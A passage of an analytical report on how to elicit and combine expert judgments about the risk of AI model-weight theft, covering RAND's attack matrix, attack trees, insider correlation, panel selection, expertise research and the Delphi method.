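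Both sides also learn from each attempt. An attacker who fails may have found out how the network is laid out, which helps the next time and could push the chance of success after ten attempts above 80 percent. A defender who notices an attempt can close the gap and look for others, which could push that chance well below 49 percent. It is safer to ask experts directly about a whole year of attempts than to calculate the answer from a score for one attempt.

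### What does an attack cost a state that already has the tools?

Experts need to know which costs to count when they judge whether an attacker can afford an attack or would be willing to pay for it. As RAND warned, the relevant cost for a state that already owns the tools is the marginal cost, the added cost of one more attack.

Suppose a state has already paid the $500,000 in RAND's example of an attack through the Chrome browser, and each use then costs $5,000 in staff time. An analyst who counts the full $505,000, rather than the $5,000 the state would spend on its next attack, may conclude that the state would save the attack for a few exceptional targets.

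The attacker classes allow for this because their budget ceilings cover only spending on the specific operation, and the infrastructure an attacker already has is defined separately. An OC4 operation with a ceiling of $10 million can therefore use tools that cost far more to develop. Past investment can be very large. The US Department of Defense, for example, allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND.

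Besides staff time, the marginal cost includes the risk that someone will discover the secret tool when it is used and fix the flaw. If this risk is 4 percent and the tool's future uses are worth $500,000 to the state, each use costs another $20,000 on average, four times the cost of the staff. A state therefore has some reason to hold back its best tools, and an expert has to judge whether a particular model's weights are worth the risk.

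Amateurs can also use tools that other people paid to develop. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

### The clarity test

Decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty, uses the clarity test, or clairvoyant test, to find gaps in a question. The test involves imagining a person who knows every fact about the past and future but refuses to make judgments. A question passes if this person could say whether the event happens without asking what the question means. *The Clarity Test*, a page by the consultancy SDG, presents the test as a way to make sure a project has a clear definition of success.

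The score for bribes and cooperation by OC3 attackers is 4, which supposedly means a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. A clairvoyant could not confirm that such an attack had succeeded without knowing which company was the target, how long the group had, what the employee had to hand over, and whether the attack still counts if the security team notices an hour later.

The last question is especially important for digital attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. It concludes that relevant tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because the simpler settings used before are no longer hard enough for AI agents. The results of such tests depend on the defenders' skill, so a question about feasibility has to specify who is defending.

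Their title also shows why the date matters. RAND defined its amateur class by the attacker's expertise, time and money. If an AI agent can supply some of the missing expertise, the same person with the same $1,000 can do more than in 2024, so the old score no longer applies even though the class definition has not changed.

### One cell rewritten

The table below shows how the cell for bribes and OC3 could be changed to pass the test. The particular numbers are examples.

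| Element | Published definition | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Most capable or arbitrary OC3 actor | A criminal group of ten experienced professionals with $1 million and nobody inside the company |
| Target | An average technology company | A named AI developer with 1,000 employees, 50 of whom can log in to the servers that hold the weights |
| Defences | Equivalent to the SL1 benchmark | Every measure in the SL1 benchmark and none from the higher levels |
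| Time window | The present | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Willingness | Part of the score | The group has already decided to offer bribes |
| Detection | Not specified | The company does not block the group's access within 24 hours |
| Outcome | A direct contribution to the theft | A bribed employee gives the group a working login to a server that holds the weights |

The question for the expert then reads:

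> A criminal group of ten experienced professionals, with $1 million and nobody inside this developer, decides to bribe the developer's employees. The developer has only the SL1 measures. What is the probability that, between 1 January and 30 June 2027, a bribed employee gives the group a login to a server that holds the weights, and the group uses it for at least 24 hours before the developer blocks it?

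A clairvoyant could answer this question from payment records and server logs. It also removes the doubt about the engineer, because only describing where the weights are stored does not count as a login.

Experts need to estimate willingness separately, as the probability that such a group, if it wants the weights, offers a bribe during those six months. Suppose they put ability at 70 percent and willingness at 50 percent. The combined chance is 35 percent, which would score 2, while ability alone would score 4. The developer can then see that its lower score depends on the group's hesitation, which halves the chance.

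The rewritten question covers less than the original. It leaves out employees who help for reasons other than money, although the vector includes cooperation as well as bribes, and its answer applies to only one developer. Answering 190 questions of this length would also exhaust the experts. It would be more practical to describe the target, its defences and the time window once for the whole matrix, then write a separate outcome for each vector. If a vector targets a particular defence, that defence would still need to be added.

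Howard gives a reason to ask about a concrete event instead of a general success rate. Knowing whether the event will happen is worth at least as much to a decision-maker as knowing the underlying rate.

A question that passes the test may still be impossible to check, because the group may never exist and a successful bribe may stay secret. But a precise outcome can make part of the question testable. For example, the SL4 benchmark includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. A developer that ran such tests could count how many employees accepted a staged offer and compare the result with the experts' predictions.

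## Should experts judge a whole theft or each of its steps?

Experts should probably judge both the whole theft and each of its steps. A question about one step is easier to answer than one about a whole theft, and the answer is easier for others to check. But combining the answers gives a reliable estimate for the whole theft only if the experts have thought of every important route and allowed for anything that affects several steps at once. RAND's matrix rates single attack vectors without combining them, so a reader can't calculate the chance of a whole theft from it.

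### Attack trees

A common way to divide an attack into steps is to draw an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe, with the attacker's goal of opening it at the top. Below the goal are four ways to reach it: picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination, or installing the safe badly so that it is easy to open later. These are OR branches, because any one of them is enough. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it, so those two steps are AND branches.

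The analyst gives a value to each branch at the bottom and works upwards. In the simplest version, the values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR goal is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND goal only if all of them are. In Schneier's example, the only attacks that remain possible are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. The values can also be costs. An OR goal then costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND goal costs the sum of its branches.

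Schneier mentions the probability of success as another possible value but gives no formulas for it. If the branches succeed or fail independently of each other, the formulas are:

- AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The second formula calculates the chance that every branch fails and subtracts it from 1.

### From single steps to a whole theft

Suppose a theft requires four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. If each step has an 80 percent chance instead, the result is 41 percent. Two experts who gave these estimates would differ by 10 points on each step and by 17 points on the whole theft.

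This makes RAND's five scores too coarse for the calculation. If four steps each score 4 (60 to 80 percent), their combined probability could be anywhere from 13 to 41 percent, so the whole theft could score 1, 2 or 3. Experts who want to combine steps need to give percentages.

Suppose there are three independent routes to the weights, each with a 24 percent chance of success. An attacker who tries all three has a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.76³) that at least one works. An attacker with time for only one attempt has a 24 percent chance. An amateur is probably closer to making one attempt, while a top-priority state operation is closer to trying all three. The same tree can therefore require different calculations for different classes of attacker.

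### How one insider breaks the multiplication

The formulas give wrong answers when several steps depend on the same thing. Suppose an employee helps the thieves in half of all attempts. With this help, each of the four steps has a 95 percent chance of success, and without it, 45 percent. The average for each step is still 70 percent, so an expert who rates the steps separately would give the same numbers as before. But the chance of the whole theft is now 43 percent instead of 24:

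0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.43

The chance is higher because thieves who have help with the first step also have it with the other three. It would be highest, at 70 percent, if all four steps succeeded or failed together.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes, as it does on repeated attempts against one company, because it lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Three independent routes at 43 percent each would give an 81 percent chance that at least one works. If all three depend on the same employee, the chance is only 56 percent. The earlier calculation also gave 56 percent, but only because the two errors happen to cancel out with these numbers.

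Insiders are a realistic example. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND noted that the threat spans many categories of attack, not only bribery and other human intelligence methods.

Developers face the same problem when they rely on several defences. The SL3 benchmark calls for two independent layers of security. If the layers are independent and an attacker gets past each one 20 percent of the time, the attacker gets past both 4 percent of the time. If one administrator's password opens both, the figure could be as high as 20 percent.

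One solution is to ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right probability for the whole theft, whether or not the steps are independent. In the example with the employee, they rise from about 70 percent to 79, 86 and 90 percent, because each success makes it more likely that the thieves have inside help. But experts have to make this adjustment in their heads, which is difficult. They may find it easier to give one set of estimates with an insider and another without, plus the chance that there is an insider.

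### Why smaller questions are useful

Few people know both how intelligence services recruit employees and how data-centre hardware can fail. Experts asked about a whole theft therefore have to guess about subjects they don't know. An attack tree splits the theft into steps, so each expert can judge the ones they understand. Schneier pointed out that a computer security expert can include a safe in a larger tree without knowing how to crack it, since only the value at the top of the safe's own tree matters. Analysts can also build a library of such trees and reuse them.

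Disagreements are easier to trace when experts judge each step of a theft. Suppose one expert gives a theft a 20 percent chance and another gives it 50. The first may be imagining a hacked supplier and the second a bribed engineer, but a reviewer couldn't tell that from the two numbers. If both experts have rated the same steps, the reviewer can see where they differ and ask for their reasons.

Judging each step also makes the estimate easier to update. When a new tool makes an attack easier, the experts need to revise only their judgments of the steps it affects, and the analyst can then recalculate the overall estimate. Recent models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which split an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, rely on this.

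### Do people estimate better in parts?

Experiments have found some benefit, though not for thefts of this kind. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, gave graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments. They compared direct estimates with estimates that the students made in parts, by way of a related event. The formula for combining the parts is:

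P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B)

For example, suppose an expert thinks a theft has an 80 percent chance of succeeding with an insider's help and a 5 percent chance without it, and that there is a 20 percent chance of an insider helping. The combined estimate of the theft's chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 20 percent.

The researchers gave the students the same questionnaire more than once to see how consistent their answers were. They measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises an answer by the square of its distance from the truth. The estimates built from parts were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to combining several answers, which reduces random errors and makes overly extreme estimates less common.

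The second effect may not carry over to a chain of steps. The formula above takes a weighted average, so the result lies between the two conditional estimates, but multiplying the probabilities of four required steps pushes the result towards zero. The experiments therefore support asking about a theft with and without an insider more directly than they support multiplying probabilities across a long series of steps. The students were also answering questions with known answers, whereas security experts have to estimate the probability of events that may never have happened.

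*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) uses a mathematical model to show how the random error in a combined estimate depends on the characteristics of its parts, and compares this error with that of a direct estimate.

Whether splitting a theft into steps improves the overall estimate depends partly on how accurate the step estimates are. Suppose experts estimate four steps, and each estimate is typically wrong by 10 percent of its value, at random. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the product is typically wrong by about 20 percent. That is better than a direct estimate that is typically wrong by 40 percent, but worse than one that is typically wrong by 15 percent.

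Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If all four estimates are 10 percent too high, the product is 46 percent too high. This could happen if, for instance, every expert underestimates how quickly a developer's security team would react.

### Missing branches

An attack tree includes only the attacks somebody thought of. Schneier recommended giving the tree to other people to add to, possibly over several months, and admitted that there was always a chance of forgetting an attack.

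Forgetting a route makes the estimate too low. With five independent routes at 24 percent each, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent, but experts who think of only three will calculate 56 percent. A forgotten step makes the estimate too high. If the theft with four steps at 70 percent each also requires a fifth, equally difficult step, its chance of success is 17 percent rather than 24.

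*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree, a diagram similar to an attack tree that shows how a system can fail. The tree in the study showed why a car might not start. One group of college students saw six types of problem, such as battery and ignition faults, plus a category for all other problems. Two other groups saw only three of the six types, plus the same catch-all category. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays from a car not starting each category caused.

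Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent of the delays to "other". One of the shorter trees left out starting system faults, ignition faults and mischief, so "other" should have risen to 46.8 percent, judging by the first group's answers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that it only doubled, and that students who saw the shorter tree assigned many more delays to the three types still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

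Expertise only partly corrects this bias. When the researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as other people. In a later study of the same bias, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely.

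RAND's experts were in a somewhat similar position when they commented on the researchers' list. Unlike the students, they could suggest additions, but the matrix has no row for "all other attacks", so an expert who expected an unlisted attack to be the most likely had nowhere to record that estimate.

### Does a more detailed question get a higher answer?

Adding more branches fixes the omissions but can also raise the estimate by itself. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and different descriptions of the same event can lead to different answers. Their formula for the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

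P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s stands for support, or how strong the evidence for each hypothesis seems to the person judging it. Unpacking a hypothesis, or listing the specific ways it could be true, generally increases its support.

Suppose "someone steals the weights" has a support of 30 for a particular expert and "nobody steals them" has 70. The expert would put the probability of theft at 30 percent. If the question lists theft by an employee, a criminal group, a foreign state or a supplier, the support for theft might rise to 50. The answer would then be 50 ÷ 120, or 42 percent. If the question instead lists the ways a theft could fail, the support for "nobody steals them" might rise to 100, and the answer would fall to 23 percent. (The support values are invented.)

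A detailed attack tree may inflate the estimate, but a brief question about the whole theft may lead experts to overlook real possibilities. The theory predicts how the answers will change, but not which is closest to the truth. A fair question would describe success and failure in similar detail.

Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge the parts of an event separately, their estimates add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that this gap is larger for probabilities than for frequencies. It may therefore help to ask experts how many of 100 such operations would succeed. But this would not solve the problem of missing branches, since the students in the car experiment overlooked them even when estimating delays out of 100.

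### Attackers can change routes

When a developer blocks one method, the attacker may choose another. In one version of Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person more, the bribe might cost $80,000. But the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

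An analyst who looked only at bribery would conclude that the cost of the attack had quadrupled, when it had tripled. The difference can be larger for probabilities. If three routes each have a 24 percent chance of success and the developer closes one, an attacker with time for only one attempt can pick another and still have a 24 percent chance.

An attack tree can account for an attacker who changes routes after the first one fails, but only if the new route is already in the tree. An expert who judges the whole theft can also allow for routes the attacker invents along the way, though others can't easily check how much the expert has allowed for this.

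Long calculations can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated the probability of a core melt in a nuclear reactor. A review committee later said it was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues quote the committee's reasons, which include inconsistent treatment of uncertainty throughout the calculations. But the review also supports judging each step, because a single overall guess would have given the committee no calculations to examine.

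### Where RAND's matrix fits

RAND's matrix lies between the two approaches. It divides theft into attack vectors but doesn't show which are alternatives and which an attacker would need to combine. RAND says that analyzing vectors "in isolation" leaves out attackers' ability to combine them creatively, as well as parts of an operation that aren't attack vectors. An explicit analysis of these was beyond the scope of the matrix's chapter.

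Multiplying the scores' probabilities would not fill this gap, because it would count some steps more than once. RAND's definition of success already includes the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks that are necessary first. In the earlier example of four steps at 70 percent, if each step requires all the ones before it, the chances under RAND's definition would be 70, 49, 34 and 24 percent. The last figure is already the chance of completing all four steps, whereas multiplying the four figures would give less than 3 percent.

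The security levels involve judging whole operations. A system at SL3, for example, should likely thwart a criminal group's attack by any combination of vectors. RAND says the experts' views on how attackers combine vectors influenced the levels indirectly, through the experts' assessments and recommendations. But it did not publish those views as numbers, so readers can't compare them with the matrix.

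### Asking for both

In a mixed design, each expert would first estimate the chance of a whole theft by a particular attacker from a particular developer. The expert would then rate each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The researchers would combine these ratings, show the expert both results and ask them to explain any gap. Because the first answer may influence the second, half the experts could start with the steps.

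Suppose an expert gives the whole theft a 45 percent chance, but the ratings for the steps combine to 24 percent. There are several possible explanations:

- The expert was assuming that an insider would help in half of all attempts and had not allowed for this in the later steps. With the numbers used earlier, correcting this raises the calculated figure to 43 percent.
- The expert had a second, equally promising route in mind that was not in the tree. Adding it raises the figure to 42 percent.
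- The expert was thinking of one memorable theft and, after going through the steps, lowers the estimate for the whole.

The first two explanations lead to almost the same number but call for different defences. If the first is right, the developer should guard against insider threats, which affect every step. If the second is right, it needs to protect a route it had overlooked.

If experts agree on every step but disagree about the whole theft, they must disagree about something that the tree leaves out. If nearly all of them rate the whole theft as more likely than their estimates for the steps imply, the tree may lack a route or a shared cause, or they may all be overestimating the whole for the same reason. If some rate it as more likely and others as less likely, random error is a more plausible explanation.

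The researchers should keep the original answers as well as the revised ones. An expert can remove a mismatch between two numbers by changing one of them, and both could still be wrong.

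## Which experts should be asked?

For each attack vector, researchers should ask several people who have carried out, stopped or investigated that kind of attack and learned how it ended. They should come from more than one profession, because people in any one profession see only some of the attacks. Seniority and reputation are weaker reasons for choosing someone than they seem. Even a large panel may include only one or two people who know a given subject well.

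### The two RAND panels

For the 2024 study, RAND grouped its 32 interviewees mainly by where they worked.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff of frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff of frontier AI companies | 6 |
| National security officials specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
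| Insider-threat experts | 2 |

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for the kind of company the study was meant to advise, and the four independent experts had previously worked for such companies. RAND thanks 18 contributors by name but doesn't give their employers. The others chose to remain anonymous.

For the 2026 study of know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grouped their 20 participants by subject instead.

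| Expertise | People |
|---|---|
| Security engineering | 4 |
| Security leadership | 4 |
| Human intelligence attacks | 3 |
| Hardware security | 3 |
| Security product management | 2 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 |
| Radio and other over-the-air attacks | 1 |
| AI research | 1 |
| AI safety | 1 |

Some participants reportedly had more than one area of expertise, but the numbers add up to exactly 20, so the table presumably lists each person once, under a main subject. A security engineer who also knew a lot about supply chains would then not be counted as a supply chain expert.

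The two tables are hard to compare because the first doesn't show how many people understood hardware and the second doesn't show how many worked for AI developers. Still, the 2026 panel seems to have had fewer people from the AI side (two of 20, against up to ten of 32) and a larger share of specialists in attacks through people (three of 20, against two of 32). This may be one reason it rated human intelligence threats so much higher.

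### How many specialists are behind one score?

Software supply chain attacks scored highly for every class of attacker in 2026, yet the table lists only one specialist in them. The security engineers would have known something about them too, since they work with outside software. The panel also had one specialist in radio attacks, and the three hardware experts may have helped with those.

In the 2024 study, the six national security officials were probably the best placed to judge top-priority state operations (OC5). If each had commented on ten of the 38 vectors, chosen at random, the average vector would have had comments from 1.6 officials. About half of the vectors would have had comments from one official or none, and about six would have had none. The officials presumably chose subjects they knew, which would have improved the quality of the comments but left some vectors with fewer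 comments than random choice would have.

When few people rate a vector, each has a large influence on the score. If one of three raters is replaced by someone whose score is two points higher, the average rises by 0.67, which is often enough to change the rounded score. With 20 raters, it rises by only 0.1.

RAND found that its experts' opinions varied relatively little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The last three subjects may be harder to judge, but many of the experts may also have been commenting outside their field, since most of the panel came from information security or AI.

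### What each profession sees and misses

People who break into systems for a living know which methods work, including some that defenders consider impossible. They may also remember their successes better than their failures, though this is only a plausible guess. Even if they remember accurately, their success rates need adjusting because authorised tests differ from real attacks. In the tests RAND recommends for SL3, the outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Authorised testers also don't risk prison, but they presumably can't threaten an engineer's family. Neither panel's table has a category for people with offensive experience, though some participants probably had it.

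Defenders learn mostly from detected attacks. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. This can bias even good statistics. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But thieves who behave normally are probably less likely to be caught, so the share among all thieves could be lower.

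Intelligence officers know of operations that never became public, though they usually can't describe them. An officer may know one country's methods well but have to guess how another country weighs the risks. RAND's six officials specialised in information security, so they may not have had experience of recruiting agents or breaking into buildings.

Employees of AI developers know where the weights are, who uses them and which documented protections are not in place. Jason Clinton, one of the experts RAND thanks, was head of information security at the AI developer Anthropic when he told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the weights. But even someone with his experience knows mainly one company, and the matrix describes attacks on an average technology company.

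Clinton also said, "There are no AI security experts". He was looking for good security engineers who could learn quickly, because what was true a month earlier had often changed completely. The interview dates from around the time of RAND's 2023 interim report, and people have had time to gain experience since then. But when RAND's experts rated attacks specific to AI, hardly anyone could have been dealing with such attacks for long.

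### Who benefits from a high rating?

A security chief can cite a high threat rating to argue for a bigger budget. A head of research may prefer a low rating, because the protections prompted by a high one would slow the work. The 2024 panel included both security staff and other senior staff of AI companies, so these interests may have partly offset each other, though nobody has measured whether they did.

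Companies that sell security products and services also have an interest in the experts' verdict, because a higher rating can mean that more developers need a measure they sell. RAND's SL3 benchmark, for example, includes tests of the defences by a well-funded outside team. RAND doesn't say whether any of its six industry experts worked for companies that sell such tests.

Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND study, is chief executive of Irregular, a security firm that works for AI developers and presents the study on its website. RAND disclosed his outside affiliation, listing him under Pattern Labs while the other authors were at RAND. Such a firm has useful knowledge of several developers' defences that few outsiders have, but it could also gain business if developers adopt stricter requirements. Readers need to know about the affiliation to judge the study, though it is not evidence that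 anyone inflated a rating.

RAND says it guards against conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the 2024 study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues funded theirs with gifts, grants and operating income, and state that donors have no influence on the findings. Neither panel description gives comparable information about the experts. The 2026 workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, which encourages honesty but makes participants' interests harder to check.

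Researchers could disclose panel members' interests without naming anyone, by reporting how many members hold shares in an AI developer, sell security services or would have to carry out the recommendations. They could also recalculate each score without the members who have a particular interest, and publish both versions if the score changes.

### When does experience make someone an expert?

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. They had expected to disagree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often works.

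Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, and could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. By contrast, political experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible.

Experts can learn much more from experience about some attacks on AI developers than about others. The examples below apply the two conditions to some of these attacks.

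| Question | When the expert learns the answer | Opportunity to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Will employees click on a link in a test email? | Within days | Good |
| Can a tester get in through this type of software flaw? | During the test | Good |
| Will an engineer accept a bribe? | Often never, if the expert is a defender; fairly soon, if the expert recruits agents | Depends on the profession |
| Can a state get an agent hired and keep the agent undetected? | Possibly after many years | Poor for most people |
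| Would a state use its army to seize model weights? | There are no known cases | None |

The same person can therefore be an expert on one row of RAND's matrix and not on the next. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. The finding about analysts may not apply to an intelligence officer judging bribery, because an officer who recruits agents finds out whether they cooperate, while an analyst interprets information about other people's actions.

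People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted. A security team that believes its colleagues would never take a bribe won't investigate bribery, so it will find no cases and become more certain.

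Confidence is not a reliable way to choose experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how well the available information fits together, not on how good that information is. Several reports that repeat one weak source can make someone very sure. Recognising when a situation is new is a better sign of expertise. Researchers should therefore let experts answer "I don't know" and record how often they do. In the 2024 study, this would also have shown why an expert skipped a vector.

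These conditions apply to intuition, but an expert can also reason from documented cases. Someone who has never dealt with a bribe may still give a useful answer based on court records. But experience is a poor reason for a rating if the expert never learns how such attacks turn out.

### Are the most respected experts the most accurate?

RAND describes 20 of its 32 interviewees as "senior" or "prominent". There is little evidence that choosing experts by seniority or prominence, though natural, finds the most accurate ones.

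Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested it with 123 participants in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. They rated how well they and the others would do on questions about their field, then answered five to ten such questions. They then saw the group's estimates, discussed them in most cases, and answered again in private.

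The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. The correlation between participants' self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94 in every workshop, even where most had only just met and had heard an introduction of about a minute. Colleagues also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured each person's error, so if the most respected people had been the most accurate, the correlations between rating and error would have been close to −1. They ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 for the first answers and from −0.47 to 0.12 for the second, and none was statistically significant. But the workshops were small, and five of the six correlations for the second answers were negative, so the results don't rule out a modest link.

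In nearly every workshop, the group's average was about as accurate as the most respected person's answer, or more accurate. This comparison favours the group, because the average was taken after the discussion and the individual's answer before it. The result still gives researchers little reason to rely on one famous expert.

Some qualifications may predict an expert's accuracy better than general status does. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* reports that people with a relevant formal qualification were more accurate at diagnosing skin softened by moisture around a wound, while years of work experience made no significant difference. Confidence was also associated with accuracy, so it can be informative in some tasks. For a panel on model theft, training in a particular method of attack may therefore be a better criterion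 than job title, though nobody has tested this.

Researchers can also test candidates with seed questions, whose answers the researchers already know or will soon learn. In the study by Burgman and colleagues, each group had at least one member who was consistently fairly accurate, and researchers can use a test to find such people when they can't identify them by reputation. But good seed questions are likely to be about software flaws or phishing, and someone who answers them well may know nothing about espionage.

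### Experts who recommend each other

RAND asked its interviewees whom else to consult, a method called snowball recruitment. This is useful in a field where many of the best-informed people keep a low profile, but interviewees tend to recommend people they know, who may have worked in the same places and read the same reports.

Experts found through snowball recruitment are not necessarily less accurate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared 76 participants in a study about the Great Barrier Reef. Eighteen had joined on another participant's recommendation, and the rest through conferences, advertisements, professional networks or help with the project. There was no clear difference in accuracy between these groups. The main risk of snowball recruitment is that the experts make the same mistakes, so their agreement looks more convincing than it is.

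*Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes*, a study of claims about animal intelligence, similarly warns that a few closely associated experts may come to share an opinion without realising it.

Security experts can also share assumptions without knowing each other. RAND notes that many of its interviewees had been influenced by the Cybersecurity Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's widely used guide to managing security risks. If three experts base a rating on the same newspaper article about a bribed employee, they have provided only one piece of evidence. Asking each expert for their source would reveal this.

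The two RAND studies are not fully independent either. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both, and the second study kept the first one's attacker classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also drew on their own experience of AI security and intelligence operations to identify attack vectors, so they were in effect additional experts. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker support than agreement between two separate teams would be.

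### How large should a panel be?

Shared mistakes limit how much a larger panel helps. If *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the average of *n* equally accurate experts is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

| Experts asked | Independent experts, if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
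| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

Nobody knows the correlation for either RAND panel, but if it were 0.3, asking 100 experts instead of eight would add the equivalent of less than one independent opinion.

Adding experts from a different profession can help more than adding experts from the same one. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a profession and none between professions. Four experts from each of two professions would then be worth 4.2 independent experts, which is more than 100 experts from a single profession would be worth. Real professions will share some mistakes, so the benefit will be smaller. The new members also need to know something about the attack, or they will mainly add random error.

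Researchers should therefore decide how many experts they need in each subject instead of aiming for a total. For example, five specialists for each of RAND's nine categories of attack vector would make 45 places, which 23 people could fill if nearly all covered two categories. That is fewer people than RAND interviewed in 2024. Finding five people for the rarest subjects would be harder, since few people have worked on a top-priority state operation and even fewer are free to discuss one.

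## How do interviews, workshops and Delphi rounds shape the answers?

The same expert may give a different answer depending on who else is in the room, whether someone has already suggested a number and whether anyone asks for reasons. Interviews are good for collecting attack methods and explanations but rarely produce comparable numbers. The best-supported way to get numbers is to have experts estimate alone, exchange reasons and then estimate alone again. The Delphi method does this without the experts meeting. It has usually been more accurate than an ordinary meeting, but few studies have compared the two directly, and many of the participants were students.

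### The Delphi method step by step

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe its classical form. For attacks on AI developers, it would work like this:

1. Each expert privately lists the attack vectors that matter. The facilitator, who runs the study, merges the lists into one questionnaire.
2. Each expert fills in the questionnaire alone, giving a number for each attack.
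3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
4. The experts answer again. The facilitator may ask those outside the middle half for their reasons, and passes these on without names.
5. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The median or mean of the final answers is the group's judgment.

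The Delphi method has four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Norman Dalkey helped develop the method and tested it in a series of experiments. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains that anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, since how much someone talks in a meeting has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback filters out talk that serves personal or group interests instead of the problem. The statistical summary counts every answer and lets experts keep disagreeing. Rowe and Wright add that repeated rounds let people change their minds without losing face.

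Most Delphi experiments skip the open first round and repeat the questionnaire only once or twice. Rowe and Wright think three rounds with a fixed questionnaire are enough. In one experiment accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while in another it rose until the fourth. More people also drop out when there are more rounds.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An early intelligence study, the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971), ran from November 1970 to April 1971. CIA employees rated numerically how much priority the Soviet Union would place on improving various strategic options, which is similar to rating how willing a state would be to steal model weights.

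### The first published use

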